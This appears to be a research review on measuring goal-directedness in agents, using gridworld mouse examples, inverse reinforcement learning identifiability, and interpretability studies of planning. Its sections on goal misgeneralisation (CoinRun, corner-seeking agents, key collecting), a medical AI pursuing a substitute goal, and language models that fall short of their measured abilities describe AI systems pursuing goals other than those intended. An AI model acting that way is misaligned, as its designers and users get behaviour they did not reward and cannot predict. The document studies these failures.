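Suppose a mouse starts in the top left corner of an empty 5 × 5 board, with the cheese in the bottom right. One policy follows the fixed sequence "four right, four down", so the state has to include the number of moves so far. Another policy reads the cheese's position, moves along the row to the cheese's column, and then goes up or down to the cheese. Both policies make the same eight moves on this board, so any measure computed only from those moves gives them the same value.

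If the cheese moves to the bottom left, the sequence misses it but the second policy still reaches it. Changing the start reveals less. On the 5 × 5 board, the sequence reaches the bottom right corner from every square because the walls stop the mouse from overshooting. The sequence also works from the centre of a 7 × 7 or 9 × 9 board. On an 11 × 11 board, the mouse stops short because the corner is five squares from the centre in each direction.

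To turn this into a score, an experimenter can choose a family of environments and average the share of the optimal value that the policy gets in each:

score(π) = average over environments e of V_π(e) / V*(e)

V_π(e) is the policy's expected return in environment e, and V*(e) is the best return any policy could get there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mouse that wastes two moves on its way to the cheese gets 81% of the optimal value. If every environment in a family counts equally, the two policies score:

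| Family of environments | Fixed sequence | Reads the cheese's position |
|---|---|---|
| Original board only | 100% | 100% |
| Cheese bottom right, any start | 85% | 100% |
| Start top left, cheese anywhere | 33% | 100% |
| Any start, cheese anywhere | 15% | 100% |
| 11 × 11 board, start in the centre, cheese bottom right | 0% | 100% |
| Original board with one obstacle anywhere | 70% | 70% |

The sequence gets 33% in the third row because it passes through 8 of the 24 squares where the cheese could be. In the last row, both policies fail when the obstacle is on their shared route, which covers 7 of the 23 squares where the obstacle could be. The policy that reads the cheese's position keeps walking into the obstacle, like the marble behind its barrier. A policy that plans on a full map would score 100% in every row.

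Varying only the obstacles would therefore make the two policies look equally good, while varying only the start would show a modest difference. Reporting results for each kind of change separately is more informative than averaging over all of them. A low score also doesn't prove that the mouse has no goal, since its goal may be the corner rather than the cheese.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, score persistence and plasticity separately. If G of N moves go towards the goal, and a randomly moving system would make a share R of its moves in that direction, then

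persistence = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

They applied this to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel with a chemical attractant at one end. Persistence was only about 0.04 along most of the channel. With R = 0.5, this means 52% of the half-second moves went towards the attractant.

Lee and McShea measure plasticity by plotting the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and taking 1 divided by the slope. A system that always goes straight to the goal scores 1, the intended maximum. The fixed sequence on the 5 × 5 board with the cheese in the bottom right also scores 1 if we count only squares travelled, because its path from any start is as long as the distance. Lee and McShea acknowledge that their plasticity measure, unlike their persistence measure, doesn't correct for the shape of the space.

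### Near-identical policies with different MEG scores

A policy's choices affect which situations it encounters, and MEG scores only the behaviour in those situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can therefore get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently in the start state.

Suppose a mouse starts between two rooms. In either room, it will choose ten times between a side with a crumb and a side without. Two mice both always take the crumb in the left room and choose at random in the right room. They differ only in their first move, with one going left and the other going right. If the goal is to collect crumbs, both rooms offer the same opportunities, so the first move adds nothing to either score. The mouse that goes left scores 0.69 nats per choice, or 6.9 nats in total, while the mouse that goes right scores 0. With a hundred choices in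 each room, the gap would be 69 nats.

If an experimenter instead puts each mouse in each room half the time, both mice get 75% of the crumbs and score 1.3 nats. If 90% of the runs take place in the left room, both score 4.9 nats. Choosing the starting points by hand makes the comparison fair, but the scores then depend on the experimenter's choice.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions could also separate true goals from spurious ones, because a spurious goal predicts the system's behaviour only under the original conditions.

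### Failures that an average hides

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, tested trained policies on every combination of start and goal. Each policy came from a small neural network that learned to estimate values from the positions of the agent and the goal. The only reward was for reaching the goal. On an open 8 × 8 grid, the main training method averaged a 44% success rate over 20 training runs, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 67%.

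The grids and the tested policies are deterministic, so for a given goal each square leads to exactly one next square. An observer who follows these steps from any square will end up at the goal, at some other square where the agent stays put, or in a loop. Dash worked out where every square leads for 7,760 combinations of training run and goal, taken from five settings that included a larger grid and a grid with a bottleneck:

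| Where the squares lead | Share of combinations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| At least three quarters lead to the goal | 17% | 94% |
| At least half lead to one other end point | 54% | 7% |
| Split among several end points | 25% | 24% |
| Other | 4% | 55% |

The average success rate mixes goals that a policy reaches from almost every starting square with goals that it rarely reaches. The two kinds can be close together. In one training run, the policy reached a goal at (3, 4) from every starting square, but when the goal was at (4, 3), it ended up elsewhere from most of them.

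A quick check finds most of these failures by counting how many of the squares next to the goal lead into it. If none do, the agent can't reach the goal from anywhere. In the main setting, Dash flagged a goal if at most half of its neighbours led into it. This rule caught 93% of the goals with a success rate below 25%, and 92% of the goals it flagged had a success rate that low. The check can miss a failure when all the neighbours lead into the goal but more distant squares lead elsewhere. An experimenter who tested only starts near the goal would miss the same failures.

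When the policy reaches the same unrewarded end point from half the grid, it is plastic with respect to that end point, as the marble is with respect to the bottom of the bowl. It would be premature to call this end point the policy's goal. A false peak in the network's value estimates is a more likely explanation. Dash trained each network for only 500 episodes, with one round of updates after each, so the failure rates may be a poor guide to how well-trained policies behave.

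### A language model on rotated grids

Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like, with ten runs on each. They then changed the grids in four ways that keep the difficulty the same: reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their metrics. On the open 5 × 5 board, the sequence "four right, four down" would still reach the goal after the transposition, which leaves both corners where they are, but not after any of the other three changes.

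Changes that made the grids harder did lower the model's performance. Its share of optimal moves fell from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes, and from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. The model therefore looks fully robust or quite fragile depending on which changes are included in the family of test environments.

The experiments with a key resemble a devaluation test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key and reached its target in every run. Without the door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, so it seems to treat the key mostly as a means of reaching the target. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it still sometimes picks up the unneeded key because of associations learned in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games.

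The 67.3% pickup rate on the grid with two equally short routes is harder to interpret, because a model might favour one route for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a habit of going right first. The best baseline is therefore how often it takes the same route when the key is missing. The model also succeeded less often with the key present (71.4% of runs) than without it (75.5%), but with about a hundred runs of each kind, this gap could easily be due to chance.

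The model may make some wrong moves because it represents the grid incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues investigated this using the maps their classifiers had decoded from the model's activations. The better classifier identified about 70% of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the model and its target within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded one. Some of this agreement is probably chance, since even a random move is often right on an inaccurate map. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the classifiers found, because altering the activations changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once.

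### Unable or unwilling

A system can also fail in a changed environment because it doesn't use abilities that it has. The capability-adjusted score of Everitt and colleagues is meant to detect this. One of their block-stacking tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three to five blocks that are each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by only 0.2 cm. The researchers then estimate the best return within the model's abilities as follows:

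1. Ask the model to do nothing but estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. Add errors drawn from this record to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note how tall a tower they really make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

If the model's own towers are shorter than this average, it is not using its full ability to measure. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Some models showed a similar gap in building. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they first had to work out which arrangement to build.

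That second task also tested persistence. The environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes added irrelevant text from Wikipedia. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high goal-directedness scores because they built about as well there as when building was their only task. A score based on performance alone would have penalized their remaining errors.

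Attributing the shortfall to unwillingness requires further assumptions, because combining several skills is itself a skill that a model might lack. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right plan. They also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. This suggests that effort plays some part, although the encouragement left much of the shortfall in place.

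The models may also have had other goals. Developers often train them to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times, so a model that stops measuring early may be competently pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

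## When one behaviour fits many goals

Suppose the cheese has been in the top right corner of the nine-square board on every run, and the mouse has always gone straight there. The mouse may want the cheese, or to reach that corner. Someone could have proposed either goal before watching the mouse, so ruling out constant rewards and rewards designed to fit the observed behaviour doesn't show which goal it has.

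A high MEG score doesn't show which goal the mouse has. With four moves per run, a mouse that always arrives has a MEG of 3.75 nats for the cheese and 3.75 for the corner, because the two utilities are equal on every run. A hundred runs give 375 nats of evidence that the mouse has some goal, but an observer who started at even odds between cheese and corner would stay at even odds however many runs of this kind they saw.

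### Where the ambiguity comes from

Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ambiguity is "representational" if two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so that they are the same goal in different units. It is "experimental" if the rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed so far, as with the cheese and the corner.

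The simplest representational case is rescaling. Amin and Singh prove that, in runs that never end, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant can change the optimal policy if a run can end. Suppose eating the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Adding 1 to the reward for every step makes a mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 avoid the cheese, because wandering forever is then worth 10 and eating the cheese at once is worth 2.

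Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues with the proof that this never changes which policies are optimal. The amount added on entering a square cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so every route from the same start gains or loses the same total. (If runs can end, Φ must be zero at the end.)

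For example, let Φ be each square's optimal value on the nine-square board, which is 0.729 in the starting corner and 1 next to the cheese. The new rewards are:

- for a good first move, 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0
- for bumping into a wall in the starting corner, 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.073
- for eating the cheese, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0

The mouse now gets no reward for the cheese and loses reward whenever it wastes a move. The same policies are optimal here for "get the cheese" and "don't waste moves", though they sound like different goals.

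Squares the mouse never visits are another source of ambiguity. If it goes up, right, up, right, it misses four of the nine squares. Each of these lies on an equally short route to the cheese, so an optimal mouse would have gone through any that held a crumb. But it would have made the same moves if every one of them held a trap worth −1,000.

Finally, an observer who allows for mistakes has to accept that more reward functions could explain the same behaviour. Suppose the cheese is four moves away and a crumb lies one step in the opposite direction. Going straight to the cheese is worth 0.729. Fetching the crumb first delays the cheese by two moves and is worth 0.590 plus the value of the crumb. If the mouse goes straight to the cheese and the observer assumes it is acting optimally, the crumb can be worth at most 0.139. If the observer thinks the mouse may be losing up to 0.1 through mistakes,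 the crumb can be worth up to 0.239.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that requiring exact optimality rejects a reward that nearly fits along with one that doesn't fit at all. It instead scores each reward by how much return the observed policy loses under it compared with an optimal policy. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends this to an agent whose loss is known to lie between two limits, L and U, and accepts every reward under which the loss falls in that range.

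Watching a worse agent as well can considerably shrink the set of rewards that fit, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024). Suppose a second mouse with the same tastes fetches the crumb first, and we know that its return is never more than 0.05 below the optimum. The crumb must then be worth at least 0.089, and the first mouse's optimal behaviour still implies that it is worth at most 0.139.

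### How the measures handle several fitting goals

MEG depends only on the goal that best fits the behaviour, such as the narrower goal region in CliffWorld, so a second goal that fits equally well doesn't change the score.

The agent mixture adds up the goals' predictions, so its score depends on what share of the goals fit the behaviour. Suppose the observer considers ten equally weighted goals, "reach this square" for each of the nine squares and "reach the cheese". While the cheese stays in the corner, two of the ten fit, and the mixture's log loss is about ln 5, or 1.61 nats, higher than that of either goal alone. If the cheese moves around and the mouse follows it, only one goal fits and the difference is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. All else equal, the evidence that the mouse is an agent is therefore 0.69 nats stronger when we can't tell which of the two goals it has. Accidentally listing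 the same goal twice in different units has the same effect on the score.

The coherence ratio goes further in this direction, because a policy that fits many rewards gets a high score for that very reason.

None of this is a flaw if the question is whether the mouse has any goal, but a high score on any of these measures shouldn't make anyone more confident about which goal it has. The agent mixture at least gives a probability for each goal, and the probabilities for the cheese and the corner would be equal.

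### Means and ends

A goal and the means to it can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose the mouse goes left or right, and a machine then gives it cheese 90% of the time if it went right and 10% of the time if it went left. A mouse that always goes right may want the cheese or just like the right-hand square.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an intermediate variable (here, the square) is enough to predict the final one (the cheese), whatever policy the agent follows, then the agent's MEG score for the intermediate variable is at least as high as its score for the final one. The proof converts any utility function for the final variable into one for the intermediate variable. For example, if cheese is worth 1, the right-hand square gets a utility of 0.9 and the left-hand square 0.1, the expected amount of cheese in each. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions,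 so both give the same predictions and the same score.

The score for the intermediate variable can also be higher, because some utility functions over it have no counterpart over the final variable. For example, if the machine gives cheese half the time on either side, wanting cheese can't explain why a mouse always goes right, but liking the right-hand square can.

An agent directed at next week's outcomes must also look directed at tomorrow's. MacDermott and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, since an observer doesn't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. But it also means that MEG can't distinguish an agent that values tomorrow's outcome for its own sake from one that values it only for what it leads to.

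If a mouse always goes to the right-hand square, where a machine dispenses cheese, an experimenter can test whether it wants the cheese or likes the square by making the machine dispense cheese on the left instead. Given time to learn, the mouse will switch sides if it wants cheese but not if it likes the right-hand square. Kenton and colleagues' terminal links capture this difference.

The theorem also stops applying if the cheese moves from side to side and the mouse can see it, because the mouse's position alone no longer predicts whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that follows the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for its own position.

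### Trained agents that pursued the wrong goal

The same ambiguity arises with trained agents. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, the reward doesn't favour learning one over the other. This can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

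Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to dodge obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and also found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

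The CoinRun agent might have learned to run to the right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the agent was an actor-critic system, and its critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so the actor and critic had learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

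The example of the mouse that may be seeking the corner or the cheese also comes from these experiments. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training didn't fix this until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is unclear whether this was an error, because nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed this up in simpler 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends. Even an agent that moved at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out, so reaching an object was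 weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

The last example involves means and ends. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent's reward depended almost entirely on collecting keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

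Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using the agent and device mixtures. A policy qualifies if the agent mixture predicts its behaviour better than the device mixture does and it still earns little reward. They checked this on a 20 × 20 gridworld, with a goal class of every accessible square plus the goal's actual, movable position:

| Trajectory | Agent loss | Device loss | Probability of an agent |
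|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goal and start moved, policy reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure distinguishes purposeful movement from wandering, but it does not distinguish pursuit of the right goal from pursuit of the wrong one, which is why the definition needs low reward as a separate condition. The test was also easy because these trajectories came from hand-written rules instead of trained agents.

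### How rare can the revealing cases be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few revealing levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and the best possible return in any level is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. This mouse passes if training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of optimal, so the tolerated loss again determines which goals fit. After training, the mouse may fail almost everywhere.

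Their remedy is to train the policy against an adversary that chooses levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between what the policy earns and what it could have earned. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret only when the cheese is outside the corner, so the adversary keeps placing it elsewhere. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum is also within 0.01 of optimal on every mix of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in.

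In practice, the adversary has to find the levels where the goals lead to different behaviour. In mazes with the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training produced misgeneralising agents until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels did. The most advanced one worked at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but it used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly. With estimated returns, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests task, where an agent rarely discovers by chance how high a return is possible.

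### Choosing environments that identify a reward

An observer can also look for revealing environments after training. Amin and Singh show how far this can go if the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. They assume that the agent is optimal in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state it reaches, which rules out shaping. The procedure is:

1. Offer a choice between two states, by letting one action keep the agent where it is and another move it to the other state. Testing many pairs at once halves the candidates for the best state in each experiment. Find the worst state in the same way.
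2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble gives a 70% chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Adjust all the gambles after each experiment, halving the remaining uncertainty about every state.

For nine states, about 15 experiments would measure each reward to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The procedure still can't rule out a constant reward.

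An experimenter who can only build walls learns less from each environment. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it also values another square, y. When the experimenter adds walls, the agent turns out to prefer y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent stays wherever it goes, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ times as much as x, or about 48%.

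They also simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best single maze they tried left an error of more than 5 on some square. To solve this, they choose each new maze to guarantee excluding as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. This needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

Cao and colleagues study agents that make mistakes, using the same soft values as MEG. Even if the observer knows β and the exact probability of every action, one environment isn't enough to determine the reward. On the nine-square board, the reward consists of 32 numbers, one for each of four moves on eight squares. The policy provides only 24 independent numbers, because the probabilities on each square must add up to 1. That leaves eight numbers free, and Cao and colleagues' formula implies that all the rewards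 that fit the policy are shaped versions of one another.

Watching the same agent under two different discount factors provably identifies its reward up to a constant. The two rewards from the shaping example show why. With a discount factor of 0.9, bumping into a wall next to the cheese lowers an otherwise optimal mouse's return by 0.1 under either reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the bump lowers the return by 0.5 if the mouse wants cheese, but still by only 0.1 if it dislikes wasting moves. At the lower discount factor, a mouse that avoids larger losses more reliably will therefore be much more careful near the cheese if it wants cheese than if it dislikes wasting moves.

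Sufficiently different transition probabilities also identify the reward. This is consistent with the result that shaping works in every environment, because Cao and colleagues attach rewards to actions and not to where they lead. Suppose the experimenter swaps the mouse's "up" and "down" buttons. If the mouse dislikes pressing "down" in the starting corner, it will keep avoiding that button even though it now leads towards the cheese. If the mouse dislikes failing to make progress, it will start pressing "down".

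All these results identify a reward only over the states and actions the observer has listed. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a tennis player who may want simply to win, or to win within a certain time. If the states don't record the time, no choice of environment will reveal which goal the player has. Arghal and colleagues add that language models are unlikely to meet the other requirements, especially that the agent pursue its goal perfectly in every new environment.

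### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

A mouse that goes to the empty corner may want cheese and believe cheese is always in corners, so knowing the goal is not always enough to predict behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can still predict. They assume the agent chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of each action in the original environment.

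In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments to keep patients healthy. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, and blood pressure also matters. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data exactly but make opposite predictions:

| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
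|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The system's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose. The data do show that it believes B's success rate with the second drug is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than A's.

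Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one action after such a change. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in the original environment. Watching the agent in several environments can only tighten the limits on what it might do. But if the agent learns that something has changed without learning how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much earlier behaviour they have seen.

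They also consider a system that pursues a substitute for the goal its designers measured. Suppose a patient who is healthy by the hospital's measure has at least a 90% chance of being healthy by the system's own measure. The range for B's advantage then widens to between −64 and +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −100 to +100.

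## Lookup tables, internal search and the limits of behavioural evidence

Even an observer who knows a system's goal and beliefs may not know how it chooses its moves. One mouse might work out where each move leads and pick the best one, while another looks up its square in a list and makes the move written there. If the two always make the same moves, no score computed from behaviour can tell them apart:

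1. MEG, the coherence ratio and the agent-or-device comparison get all their information about the system from its policy, or from moves sampled from it. The observer supplies the rest, such as the candidate goals and the rules of the board.
2. Anyone can turn a planner into a table by running it on every square and writing down its moves. If the planner sometimes chooses at random, the table can store probabilities.
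3. The planner and the table now have the same policy, so they get the same scores. On the nine-square board with four moves, both have a MEG of 3.75 nats for the cheese.
4. More tests don't solve the problem in principle. If the observer also moves the cheese or changes what the moves do, a longer table can cover those cases too.

### Stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that holds an hour's conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block argued that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

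Nobody could build this machine, because the list would be too long to fit in the universe, but Block only needed it to be logically possible. The equivalent machine for a gridworld is easy to build, since 16 bits can store a move for each of the eight squares where the mouse has to choose.

Orseau and colleagues hold that even an entirely reactive system may strongly invite the intentional stance. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well without searching ahead.

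Unlike a Block machine, the network can't store a move for every position, because Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and the network has only a few million weights. It has to rely on patterns that many positions share. Calling a system "reactive" therefore doesn't specify how much it computes before it reacts.

### Two views of the equal score

If goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, as Dennett's account suggests, the planner and the table should get the same score, because the goal predicts their moves equally well. Someone who holds this view will expect both mice to keep reaching the cheese. If a wall then appears and only the planner goes round it, they can reply that the two policies were always different and had only agreed in the situations tested so far. They would then test more situations and recalculate the scores.

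Others hold that a system has a goal only if it represents the goal and the consequences of its actions. On this view, the score is evidence of goal-directedness but doesn't measure it directly. Someone who knows which mouse is the planner can predict how each will respond to the wall and how hard each will be to redirect. If the planner receives the new map, it should find another route, while a table with no entry for that map will do whatever its designer chose as a default. Changing the one entry that stores the planner's goal should redirect it from every square, but redirecting the table may require rewriting most of its rows.

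The disagreement doesn't affect predictions of moves on the original board. Knowing the mechanism helps in predicting moves elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee success, because a planner with an out-of-date map will walk into the new wall too.

### What a table costs

On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, a lookup table needs 2 bits for each of the 100 squares, or about 200 bits for one goal. If the goal can be any of the 100 squares, the table needs 20,000 bits. A planner needs only one program for all 100 goals, which takes the goal as an input of about 7 bits.

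The difference grows quickly if the map can also change. If ten of the squares can each be open or blocked, there are 1,024 maps and the table needs about 20 million bits. With fifty such squares, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ bits, or 2.8 million terabytes. The planner takes the map as another input, so its code stays the same length.

Broad competence is therefore evidence against a lookup table, especially if the observer knows how much memory the system has. Testing the system on goals it hasn't met before provides further evidence. Suppose its table covers 90 of the 100 goals and it moves at random for the other ten. On an open board, at most two of the four moves are best on any square, so the chance of ten best moves in a row towards one of the missing goals is at most 1 in 1,024.

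This isn't proof, because the table may be complete. All 20,000 bits fit into 2.5 kilobytes, which a computer can easily store. Environments small enough to make the measures easy to calculate also need only small tables.

A system can also be competent without either a table or a planner. The rule "move to the goal's column, then along it to the goal" gives a shortest route between any two squares on an open board. It takes a line or two of code and doesn't look ahead. The rule fails when walls block its route, so a maze is a better test than an open board, but a longer set of rules might cope with many mazes.

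### Competent agents contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent with sufficient competence across a broad range of goals must contain a model of its environment. Anyone who can query the agent can recover this model from its policy and goals. By comparison, planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a model and a policy.

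The agent in the theorem receives a goal along with everything that has happened so far, and picks an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach this square, then go left, then reach that one", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other
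- the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random
- for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate differs from P by at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method can be illustrated with the mouse on ice, which succeeds with probability 0.75 when it tries to go right. Suppose the mouse has to make 100 attempts, returning to the middle after each, and its first move commits it to the goal of succeeding either at most r times or more than r times. A perfect mouse chooses "more than r" for every r up to 74 and "at most r" from 75 onwards. An observer can infer the 0.75 from where the mouse switches.

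For goals of depth 201, the error for this probability is at most 0.043 for a perfect agent and 0.048 when δ is 0.2. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, the limit is 0.14, and longer goals would lower it.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for goals that the agent must achieve immediately after its first action. To do as well as possible at these, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities.

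The experiments tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough in practice, at least in worlds this small.

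The theorem allows the policy to be a lookup table. Richens and colleagues acknowledge proving only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. For the mouse on ice, a list with 75 entries of "more than r" followed by 26 of "at most r" encodes the 0.75. The proof needs only about n such goals for each transition, so the list can be short. A table that passes has to contain information about the environment, but whoever wrote it may have done all the planning.

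### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Agents may choose at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is somewhat weaker. With δ at 0.2 and goals of depth 201, the error on the ice is at most 0.077 instead of 0.048.

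The result also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing at all, even though such an agent may never know where it is. Because there is no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually make the required attempts. It only has to decide at the start which of the two goals is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points out that it could then achieve the goal without knowing that it had.

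This result can fail if the goals describe what the agent observes instead of the true state, and every state looks the same. The best policy then doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes suspects it may also fail if the agent has to save time, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

Cifuentes showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. On the ice, an observer can ask the mouse to choose between succeeding several times in a row and failing once. Four successes have a probability of 0.32 and five have a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for one failure. A perfect mouse therefore chooses four successes over one failure, but chooses one failure over five successes. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of success on each attempt is between about 0.72 and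 0.76.

None of this shows how the agent makes its choices. In the partly visible worlds, the optimal policy in Cifuentes's proof moves at random after its first action, which most people would not call planning.

### Looking for plans in Sokoban

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it plans. Some of the most detailed results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

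Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game's rules. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They trained simple classifiers on the network's activations, much as Arghal and colleagues did with a language model. For each square, one classifier predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and the other predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both did far better than classifiers given only the board. The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a plan whose route was blocked.

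Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network used these plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations to represent "never go here" at the squares on the short route and movement along the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

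| Layer edited | Player's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits worked well for the player's route. The evidence is weakest for the box's route in the first layer, where the edits beat random ones by only about 25 percentage points. The levels were also handmade and had an obvious alternative route.

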